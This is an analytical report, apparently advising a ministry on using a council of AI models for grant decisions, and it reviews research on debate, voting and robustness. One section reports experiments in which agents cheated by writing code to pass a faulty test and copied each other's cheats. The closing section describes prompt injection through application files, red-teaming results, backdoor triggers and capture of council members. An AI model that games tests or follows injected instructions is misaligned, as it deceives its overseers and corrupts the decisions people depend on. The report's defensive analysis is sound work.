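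*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, each reconsidered its answer in three separate ways: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Even when reconsidering alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers.

The majority was right on 76.2% of questions at first, and on 77.35% both after members reconsidered alone and after full discussion. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion made 107 wrong majority answers right and 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. Without this comparison, the improvement would have seemed to come from discussion, though reconsidering alone produced the same gain. A ministry that tests discussion should also test reconsidering alone.

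### Why discussion may add nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this result. It models a member's belief as something like an urn of balls. Suppose the urn holds seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and the member answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 70% of the time. Five such members answer, and each then adds one ball to its urn for every answer given, including its own. On average, 3.5 of the five new balls are for the right answer, which makes 10.5 out of 15, so the member's chance of being right is still 70%.

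Any one discussion may move the members towards the truth or away from it, but their expected belief stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale. Discussion can still make the group less accurate, because the members' answers become more alike. Five independent members who are each right 70% of the time reach about 84% accuracy by majority vote. If they instead talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy doesn't change, the group is right only 70% of the time.

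The experiments broadly support voting without discussion. On seven sets of questions, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with a majority vote and between 65.5% and 73.8% with nine forms of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the debates between 56.7% and 69.9%. Much of Qwen's gap came from arithmetic and school mathematics, but on medical questions debate did slightly better than voting. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within two points of each other on four tests.

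Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier studies favoured debate. When they extracted the models' answers using Du and colleagues' method, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. Voting won by 94.0% to 88.7% when they told the models to state the final answer in a fixed format. Some of debate's apparent advantage may therefore have come from software misreading correct answers.

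An important gap in the theory is that it counts an argument only as one more ball, so a member in the model can't notice that a colleague has found an error in the budget. The theory also predicts that discussion is neutral, but it was harmful on the arithmetic problems. A single Qwen model was right on 81% of them, while the average member was right on only 54% in the first round of debate.

The martingale result also requires each member's belief to equal the average belief of the members it hears from. This holds when identical members all see each other's answers, but it can fail when they see only some of the answers or when the members differ, as they do in a council. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 50%. If A's urn holds 100 balls and B's only 10, one round raises their average accuracy from 70% to about 71.5%, because B's belief shifts more toward A's than A's does toward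 B's. If B has the fuller urn, the average falls to about 68.5%. Discussion between unlike members therefore helps if the members more likely to be right are also harder to sway.

There is some evidence that discussion moves members towards the right answer, though only modestly. Hao and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o answer a question and then read the other members' reasoning. Copies that were wrong at first switched to the right answer about 40% of the time when at least one other member was right, while copies that were right at first switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time. Both figures are adjusted for how many other members shared the copy's first answer. The difference wasn't enough to improve the group's vote.

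### Tests with models from different developers

Du and colleagues tested one mixed pair, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, on 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 14, Bard solved 11, and the two together solved 17. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports a larger test with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after discussion.

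| Group of three | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Across all the mixed groups, accuracy fell in 15 of 21 comparisons, though many of the changes were small. The members of these groups differed widely in ability. On the common-sense questions, GPT-4o-mini alone was right 75% of the time and Mistral 42%, and a ministry would be unlikely to appoint a member that far behind. Among models of similar size, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups only occasionally beat the best group of identical models.

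*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports the most favourable results for discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite exchanged very short messages in a chat room for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. They estimated the number of disks in a jar, reviewed research papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent and forecast the football World Cup. On all four tasks, the agreed answer had a smaller error than the average of the three initial answers. On the disk task, the mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on either of the two tasks where the researchers tested this.

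These results are a good reason not to dismiss discussion between different models, but they don't transfer directly to a yes-or-no vote. On three of the tasks the models gave scores or probabilities, and averaging tends to pull these toward the middle. Discussion may have helped partly by making the numbers more extreme, which would matter less to a council that only grants or refuses. But this can't explain the gain on the disks. The models were also small, and the best of them alone still beat the group on three of the four tasks.

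Leading models may have less to gain from discussion. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels that looked for defects in written reasoning. Its panel of leading models found more of the defects when the members' separate reports were pooled than when the members had to reach a consensus. A member can evidently drop a correct objection during discussion. Pooling would suit a ministry that wants a list of possible problems for an official to check.

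Greater agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion worked. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), GPT-5, Claude and Gemini graded oral exams. At first Gemini gave students an average of 16.3 points out of 20, GPT-5 gave 13.7 and Claude 13.0. After discussion, Gemini lowered its average by 1.3 points and the others raised theirs by less. The paper takes this as a sign of genuine revision, because the most lenient grader moved furthest. But Gemini was outnumbered two to one, and conformity would have had the same effect.

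### Conformity and one faulty member

Models respond strongly to how many others hold a view. Hao and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4o the answers of four peers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer made little difference, and most of the improvement came when right answers were no longer outnumbered. A vote already counts how many members hold each view, so following the majority in discussion adds nothing.

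Larger groups override correct minorities more often. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of three overrode a correct minority in 11.4% of cases and groups of seven in 17.7%. The share of cases in which a correct minority prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%.

A member that gives in to the majority may have changed only its stated answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after scripted colleagues unanimously asserted a wrong answer to questions that require an intermediate fact. Members that gave in often still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer while stating the majority's. A unanimous vote after discussion can thus conceal disagreement that a vote beforehand would have shown.

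One persuasive member can also steer a group, according to earlier research cited in *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026). Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a model that reads its colleagues' views and makes the final decision, much like a chair model. Its accuracy fell when more of the colleagues were misleading, when they were more capable, and when their arguments were longer. A faulty member may change other members' votes in a discussion, whereas in a plain vote it controls only its own, however well it writes.

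### How cheating spreads between agents

Members can copy each other's conduct as well as their answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

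Agents working in teams could read their teammates' earlier work, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without any labels, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time.

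An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations: an accepted cheat looks like permission, and any visible cheat shows agents how to do it. The second would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Whether agents cheated depended heavily on the problem and the model. None of the 3,055 agents given a second problem in the network experiment cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models in general resist copying cheats. In a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

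Council members might share a record of past decisions. If one member approves a grant without checking whether the contractor's quote is still valid, and the software marks the decision as accepted, other members that read the record might start skipping the check. Nobody seems to have tested this with judging tasks, but the ministry can easily avoid the risk by keeping members' past reasoning out of the record until someone has checked it.

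### Ways to organize a discussion

On this evidence, a plain vote is the better default for routine grants. If the ministry also wants discussion, it should have each member submit a sealed first vote with reasons, which the software stores before any member sees another's answer. The ministry can then compare first and final votes on past applications with known answers. If discussion changed 20 outcomes, 14 for the better and 6 for the worse, that would be only weak evidence that it helps, since chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 6% of the time.

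Sealing the first votes keeps the original disagreement on record, though it can't prevent members from coordinating without messages. Each member should also be able to see its own first answer during the discussion. When *Silent Dissent* hid that answer from one small Qwen model, the share of questions on which the model switched to the majority's answer rose from 8% to 89%.

The final vote should be private too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of three AI judges were least accurate when they had to reach a consensus, and significantly more accurate when they voted after the debate. The models that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested did well by consensus, but their private answers afterwards were at least as accurate.

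The sealed votes can also determine whether members hold a discussion. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models debate only if their first answers differ, and other models vote if the two can't agree. This saves money but misses every mistake the first two models share. A council of five could discuss only its split votes, as long as an official spot-checks the unanimous ones.

Experiments directly support making the exchange anonymous. In ordinary debate prompts, labels tell each model which answer is its own and which came from a colleague. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, the rate at which members abandoned a right answer for a colleague's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of corrections fell by only 14.9%. The main experiments used copies of one model, each of which saw one colleague's answer.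 A council of different models would also have to remove the developers' names, and writing style could still reveal which model wrote an answer, as it can in peer ranking.

The ministry could go further and let members exchange only evidence, such as "the quote on page 7 expired in March", without votes or recommendations. This should reduce the pressure to conform, since members wouldn't know which side was winning, and software could check that each quoted passage is in the file. It would also keep out the long arguments that misled the deciding model in Ko and colleagues' experiments. But no one seems to have tested this design directly, and a faulty member could still mislead the others by choosing which facts to mention.

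One round of exchange is probably enough. In *Debate or Vote*, when every model saw all the others' answers, Qwen's average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, and Llama's fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic improved for up to four rounds, so the ministry could test a second round on past applications before ruling it out.

An assigned critic, a member told to argue against the emerging majority, is harder to recommend. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models faced seven colleagues, most or all of whom gave the same wrong answer. When one colleague dissented, conformity fell only from 7.1% to 6.0% among large models and rose slightly among small and medium ones. Dissent had more effect in Vaid's experiments. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one honest warning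 in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning, so a critic should speak before the others see how the vote is going.

Those warnings were also true. A critic that must always object will often argue against a correct majority. In the example of 1,000 applications, correct two-to-one majorities outnumber wrong ones by four to one. It would be safer to ask every member for the strongest evidence against its own vote and let the members read that evidence before they vote again.

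## Comparing the council with its best single member

A council of five costs several times as much to run as one model, so the ministry needs to know whether the council decides better than the single model it would otherwise use. Many published tests don't settle this because they compare a group of models with its average member, and a group can easily beat its average member while doing no better than its best one.

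### Choosing what to compare

Sometimes beating the average member is a mathematical certainty. Suppose two members forecast whether the school's contractor will finish on time. One puts the chance at 60% and the other at 90%, and the contractor does finish on time. The usual penalty for a forecast is the squared distance from the outcome, so the penalties are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.1² = 0.01, or 0.085 on average. The average forecast, 75%, has a penalty of only 0.0625. The general rule is:

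Penalty of the average forecast = average penalty − variance of the forecasts

The variance can't be negative, so the average forecast never does worse than the average forecaster. But the ministry would have done much better here by asking only the second member. A vote can do worse than the average member, but the average member is a weak standard for votes too, because one poor model can lower the average while the others outvote it.

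Comparing the council with its best single member is fairer, provided the ministry picks that member beforehand. If five members are each right on 80% of applications, the top scorer on a sample of 100 will get around 84% by luck. The ministry should therefore pick the best member on one set of past applications and compare it with the council on another. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which tests models that interpret images, sets a stricter standard by picking the best member in hindsight for each combination of dataset, prompt and random seed. A council that narrowly misses this standard may still beat any member the ministry would have picked in advance.

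The best member should also get the same budget as the council. Suppose it gets 8% of applications wrong on every run, and has a one-in-five chance of error on each run for another 20%. A single run is then wrong 12% of the time. If the ministry runs the model five times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to 9.2%, because the majority outvotes most of the occasional mistakes. A council with a 10% error rate would be more accurate than one run of this model but less accurate than the majority of five.

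### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Early results favoured mixing different models. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues had a panel of three smaller models, which they called PoLL, grade other models' answers. The panel outperformed GPT-4 as a judge at less than a seventh of the cost. GPT-4 wasn't on the panel, so this is evidence that a cheap panel can replace an expensive model, but it doesn't show how much the panel improved on its own best member.

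*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of models arranged in layers, where each model reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes its own. Using only freely downloadable models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. The score is the percentage of answers that a GPT-4-based judge prefers to reference answers, adjusted for length.

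Li, Lin and colleagues replied the following year in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025). They used six models that individually scored between 25.4% and 53.1% on the same test. A two-layer mixture of all six scored 59.1%. They then replaced the six models' answers with six answers from the best model alone and kept the same model to combine them. This version, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%. The mixture scored 22 points above its average member and 6 above its best member, but almost 7 below the combination of six answers from that best member.

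To find out why, Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments with different mixtures of three small models. They measured quality as the average accuracy of the models that supplied the answers. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. They then fitted a simple equation to the results:

Accuracy of the mixture = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

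Both coefficients were positive, so diversity helped at a given level of quality, but quality mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with 2.6 more points of accuracy on general knowledge, 4.5 on reasoning about code and 4.7 on mathematics. The same increase in diversity went with 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 more points. The two usually conflict, because adding a different model to a group built around the best one nearly always means adding a worse one.

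Mixing did better when the models were equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% on general knowledge. Six answers from Llama led to a score of 71.3%, six from Qwen to 69.0%, and three from each to 70.7%. The mixture scored slightly lower than Llama alone, but nobody could have told from the models' separate scores that Llama would gain more from repetition. A ministry that can't tell which of two models is better can mix them to avoid relying entirely on the worse one.

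Mixing models also did slightly better when each model was best at a different subject and the system didn't know which subject a question came from. The best mixture averaged 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for repeating the best all-round model. But sending each question to the specialist for its subject gave 62.7%. If one member is clearly best at reading building regulations and another at checking budgets, the ministry may do better to give each the part it is good at than to have both vote on everything.

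These experiments don't apply directly to a council that votes. A model that combines six texts can take the best passage from each, but six votes to grant or refuse can't be combined that way, so repetition probably helps a voting council less. Repetition also offers no protection against capture. But the experiments did establish that any claim for mixing models has to be judged against repetition.

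### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence for mixing models comes from a test that compared groups with single models using the same number of answers. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, collected answers from 15 freely downloadable models to questions from 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge. For each question, they took a majority vote over about 40 answers, either all from one model or split equally among a group's members. Across 586 groups whose members were strong and closely matched on separate tasks, the group's accuracy was on average 9.7% higher than its worst member's, 3.7% higher than its median member's and 1.3% higher than its best member's. These are relative gains, so a 1.3% gain on an 80% score is about one percentage point.

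The gain over the best member is small but fairly dependable, since 92% of the groups beat their best member even though Till and colleagues identified that member with hindsight. The result is less firm than the number of groups suggests, because all 586 draw on the same 15 models and the same questions. Each model also casts several votes instead of one. In a group of five, each model supplies eight answers. A model that gives the same answer every time puts all eight votes on one side, while a model whose answers vary splits its votes and has less influence. The ministry could copy this by running each member several times.

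*Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026) reports much larger gains for two groups of three models. Each model proposes an answer, scores the others' proposals without knowing who wrote them, and tries again after reading the scores and criticisms. The highest-scoring proposal wins. On a mathematics competition, the group of smaller models was right 80.0% of the time, 5.8 percentage points more than its best member, which scored 74.2%. The 48% gain reported in the paper is relative to the members' average of 53.9%, which was low because one of the three scored only 23.3%.

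Pecerskis and Smirnovs also ran the procedure with three copies of one model, but not with copies of the best member. Among the smaller models they copied Qwen3-8B, which scored 46.7% alone and 72.4% in a group of three copies. Three copies of the stronger GPT-OSS-20B might have come close to the mixed group. Among the larger models, three copies reached 88.9% and the mixed group 91.1%, a difference of two answers in 90. The competition has only 30 problems, and the researchers ran the set three or four times.

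On a programming test, the group scored 71.2% and its best member scored 52.9%. Part of this gap comes from technical failures. When working alone, Qwen3-8B returned no answer to 204 of the 344 problems and scored zero on each, although 53.2% of its first proposals inside the group were correct.

A council can also improve by learning which member's answer to trust. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small program to choose among three models' answers, using clues such as which answers resemble each other, how confident each model is and how accurate it was on earlier questions. Kallem picked the best single model on separate training questions, which a fair comparison requires. The learned rule was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a plain majority vote.

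That is the pattern one would expect from Balasubramanian and colleagues' work on weighting, but Kallem's results are weak evidence. In one of the paper's examples, two models give the right answer and a larger group gives a wrong one, which is impossible with three models. The paper also reports using 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817.

### The council that cut hallucinations

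In the blog post *When One Model Isn't Enough (and You Know It)*, guillermopower claims that three leading models together reduced hallucinations (false statements that sound plausible) from 12.0% to 7.0%. The post describes *Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that sends a question to three models and has a fourth combine their answers. The paper's results have changed greatly between versions.

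The first version, from April 2026, reported a drop from 16.7% for the best member to 10.7% for the council. The version in the blog post used mostly newer models and reported the 12.0% and 7.0%. Both versions report exactly 71.2% accuracy for the council on questions that need ten steps of reasoning, although the GPT model, the Claude model and the model that combines the answers all changed between them. This odd coincidence makes the earlier figures harder to trust.

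Wu and colleagues' September 2026 rewrite drops the 12.0% and 7.0% figures and describes a new test on 100 research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered from memory, Grok 4.6 combined their answers in two steps, and a DeepSeek model graded the results against a detailed list of criteria. The council scored 6.2 points more than GPT and 8.3 more than Gemini. Against Claude, it won on 49 questions, lost on 49 and tied on 2. Its average lead over Claude was 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61, so the test found no clear advantage over the best member.

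The table compares each mixed group with the three standards. For Pecerskis and Smirnovs, the last two columns show each group's best round, which is slightly better than the round at which the procedure would have stopped.

| Test | Average member | Best member | One model repeated | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, written answers | 37.3 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 59.1 |
| Pecerskis and Smirnovs, mathematics, smaller models | 53.9 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 82.5 |
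| Pecerskis and Smirnovs, mathematics, larger models | 73.3 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| Kallem, majority vote | 45.0 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Kallem, learned rule | 45.0 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 60.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, research questions | 66.0 | 70.5 | not tested | 71.0 |

Every mixed group beat its average member by at least 5 points. Compared with their best members, the groups scored between 3 points lower and 10 points higher. Only Li and colleagues compared a mixed group with repeated runs of the model that had scored best, and the mixed group scored lower.

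### Diagnosis and forecasting

Medical cases are closer to a ministry's work than exam questions are, because some wrong answers do more harm than others. Researchers gave twelve models 100 written cases from eye medicine and formed three councils of four models each. The councils worked like Karpathy's LLM Council, with a chair writing the final answer. The council of the developers' flagship models was right on 95.0% of cases, compared with an average of 90.8% for its members. Its answers were potentially harmful in 10.0% of cases, compared with 22.5% for its members.

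This comparison again uses the average member. Four models that were right on 95, 92, 89 and 87 cases would have the same average, and the best of them would have matched the council. The best member is less likely to have matched the council's reduction in harm, since it would have needed less than half the average harm rate. The reduction is also plausible, because a chair that reads four treatment plans can notice what one of them omits. A council that only counts votes to grant or refuse would lose this benefit unless it also collected the members' objections.

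The council of faster, cheaper models was right on 96.0% of cases, which was at least as good as the flagship council and better than the average flagship model. If that holds for grant applications, the ministry could save money by combining cheaper models, though it would first have to check the council against the best flagship model.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, took the median forecast of twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference, and a human crowd is a different standard from the best single model. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did compare councils with their best member, in tests that included football forecasts, and the best member was usually more accurate.

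### Where a council gains and where it loses

A council is most likely to beat its best member when the members are about equally good. Till and colleagues found the largest gains in closely matched groups of strong models, and Li and colleagues found that adding even one weaker model can make the result worse. They started by combining 30 answers from Qwen2-7B. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate, raised the score by around 2 points, but adding a model that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5 points. As Kohli's panel showed, matched skill isn't enough if members make the same mistakes.

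It also helps if members can check an answer more reliably than they can produce one. Pecerskis and Smirnovs make this a condition for their procedure to improve accuracy, and suggest measuring it on a small set of solved cases. The condition is plausible in mathematics, where following a proof is easier than finding one. But judging whether another member was right to refuse a grant is almost the same task as deciding the application. The advantage should be greater for parts of the decision that can be checked directly, such as whether the budget adds up or the building appears in the land register.

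Councils are most likely to lose a correct answer when only one member has it. In the September version of *Council Mode*, the final text met a requirement 99% of the time when all three members' answers met it, and 51% of the time when only one did. According to guillermopower, 41% of the errors in the earlier version were cases where one member had the correct answer and the council rejected it. The ministry can check for this in its own tests by counting how often the best member was right but was outvoted. If that happens more often than the other members correct the best member's mistakes, the best member should decide alone.

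### Money and delay

The blog post's council used 4.2 times as many tokens as a single model, cost about $125 per 1,000 questions instead of $30, and had a median response time of 7.5 seconds instead of 2.2. guillermopower concludes that a council should be used only rarely, which makes sense for a chatbot, but for a grant fund the sums are trivial. If the council really prevented 50 errors per 1,000 questions, the extra $95 would come to $1.90 per error prevented, while a single wrong decision on the school's heating involves €80,000. Cost becomes a serious objection only if the council is no more accurate than its best member.

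A council takes longer to answer than a single member. In the September test, Claude alone took just under six minutes per question. The council had to wait for its slowest member, and combining the answers took another eight minutes. A council that votes doesn't need to combine answers, but it still has to wait for the last vote. If each of five members is independently late 2% of the time, at least one will be late almost 10% of the time.

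Three matching votes out of five settle a majority decision, so the software doesn't always need to ask every member. It can ask three first, and call the fourth and fifth only while neither side has three votes. This always gives the same result as asking all five, and takes 3.6 calls on average if the members are independent and each right 80% of the time. The drawback is that the ministry has no record of how the remaining members would have voted, though it could still collect all five votes on a random sample of cases.

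The operator can also start with smaller, cheaper models and use larger ones only for doubtful cases. Pecerskis and Smirnovs simulated this on their recorded mathematics answers. Sending the larger models the 32% of questions on which the smaller models agreed least raised accuracy from 80.0% to 87.2%. Sending a random 32% would have given 83.2%, and sending every question would have given 90.0%. However, this method can't catch a mistake on which all the smaller models agree.

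### Decisions without an answer key

All these comparisons require the right answer, and in nearly all of them it is available immediately. A ministry often waits years to learn whether a decision was right. The school has eighteen months to replace its heating, and by then the council will probably consist of different models. Wu and colleagues replaced every model in their system between April and September 2026. A finding that the council beat its best member on applications from two years ago would therefore apply to models that no longer vote.

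The ministry also has no outcomes for the projects it refuses. Suppose that member A would approve 50 of 100 applications, 48 of which would succeed, and member B would approve the same 50 and 30 more, 24 of which would succeed. If the ministry judges each member only by the projects that member approved, A looks better, with a success rate of 96% against 90%. But A would have refused 24 projects that would have succeeded, and a ministry that followed A would never find out. A strict council can look better than its best member for the same reason. Funding a small random sample of the narrowly refused applications would reveal some of these mistakes, though a few of those grants would go to bad projects.

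Short-answer tests usually count every mistake equally. But a single model that wrongly approves one €800,000 project may do more harm than a council that wrongly refuses ten small repairs, even though the model made fewer mistakes. The ministry should compare the estimated cost of their mistakes as well as the number.

Some decisions have no right answer, such as the fund's choice between a school and a library. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) ran 120 deliberations on two policy questions, with models representing different values. Using a different model for each set of values significantly reduced artificial agreement, by more than changing the instructions could. The paper treats early agreement as a failure, although it would count as a success on a test with an answer key if the models agreed on the right answer.

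More disagreement doesn't make the final choice better, and an error rate can't show whether the council chooses better than its best member. The ministry could give officials both decisions, unlabeled and with the reasons for each, and ask which they would rather defend to the losing applicant. It could also submit the same case twice with the projects in a different order. If the council changes its choice less often than the best member does, it has an advantage, even when people disagree about which project deserved the money.

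## Protecting the members from outside manipulation

The ministry might accept a council that is no more accurate than its best member if the council were much harder to capture. How hard it is to capture depends on how many members an outsider has to control, and on whether one trick can control several of them at once.

### How many members an outsider must control

Suppose an outsider wants a bad application approved and has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one member. If these chances are independent, the same calculation as for independent mistakes shows that the outsider controls a majority of a three-member council in 2.8% of attempts and of a five-member council in 0.9%.

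Now suppose half of each member's 10% risk comes from a single route that compromises all the members at once, such as a passage in the application that deceives every model. The shared route works in 5% of attempts. In the other 95%, each member is compromised independently with probability 5.3%, which keeps its total risk at 10%. A majority of three is now compromised 5.8% of the time, and a majority of five 5.1%. Adding members can't reduce the risk below 5%, because the shared route compromises them all, however many there are (a common-cause failure).

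| What the outsider needs | Separate routes only | Half the risk from a shared route |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a single model | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All three, to force an approval under unanimity | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Any one of three, to block an approval under unanimity | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The last row matters if someone, such as a rival applicant for the same money, gains from a refusal, because unanimity gives every member a veto.

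An outsider can also do a lot of damage without controlling a majority. If five independent members are each right 80% of the time, they wrongly approve 5.8% of undeserving applications. If an outsider controls one member and makes it vote to approve, only two of the other four have to err, and the figure rises to 18.1%. With two controlled members, it is 48.8%. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, observed that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal voters are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. The second point does not always hold for the ministry, since honest members may split evenly over an ineligible building simply because the file is confusing.

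### Routes to a member

The easiest way to manipulate the members is through the case file, because the applicant writes it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that some scientists hid instructions in their manuscripts, where human readers wouldn't see them, asking AI reviewers for a positive review. The ministry's software can remove invisible text before any member reads the file.

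It can't strip out persuasive writing. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers and keep the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest. They changed only the abstract, which was about 3.5% of each paper. They tried three styles of rewriting, one of which exaggerated the paper's claims. For about 38% of the papers, at least one style raised the score by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone could account for up to 15%, since each paper had three tries at a 5% test, but the remaining effect is still large. Each attack cost about a dollar and took five minutes. A school could rewrite the summary of its heating project in the same way and consider it ordinary editing.

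An outsider can also manipulate a model more slowly, by planting material in the text a developer collects for training. The finished model then behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase, called a trigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes how hard such triggers are to find afterwards. Entrants in a 2023 competition received a small model with implanted triggers, along with the outputs that the triggers produced. Maloyan's best run found inputs that produced those outputs almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 out of 1. But the inputs scored only 0.17 for resemblance to the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. A ministry would find the search harder than the entrants did, since it wouldn't know which outputs to look for.

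Several members can be trained on the same poisoned dataset. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied prompts that make a model write endlessly, which would stop a council member from voting. These prompts transferred well between models fine-tuned on the same data, but poorly between models in the same family. This is another reason not to appoint two members distilled from the same teacher, even if they come from different companies.

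The last route is the weights themselves. Somebody who can alter them on the server controls that member outright. Somebody who merely steals a copy can practise on it in private, without leaving suspicious applications in the ministry's records. For a freely downloadable model, everyone already has that copy. (A developer could also build in a loyalty of its own, but that is a matter of whom the ministry appoints.)

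### How far one manipulation carries over

All five members usually read the same file, so an outsider needs one text that manipulates at least three of them. The best evidence of how hard this is comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan held with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through emails, files and web pages, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

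The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These figures are probably too high because participants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, and 44 attacks is a small sample. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Manipulations that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest.

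Strings of characters that a computer has optimized against one model transfer to other models much less well than well-written deceptions do. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings built for a small Qwen model succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models and largely failed on other families. A plausible explanation is that such strings exploit quirks of one network, whereas a well-written deception exploits the tendency to follow instructions, which every developer trains into its models. Choosing members from different developers therefore protects a council well against optimized strings but much less against well-written deceptions.

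Suppose an outsider trying to sway a majority vote writes texts that fool the council's five members 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 9% of the time. If the members' failures were independent, a text would fool at least three of them about once in 2,100 tries. But if every text that fools a more resistant member also fools all the less resistant ones, a text fools at least three members whenever it fools the third most resistant, which is 3% of the time. The truth probably lies between these extremes. A ministry worried about manipulation should therefore look at its third most resistant member, since two very resistant models can't protect a council whose other three are easy to fool.

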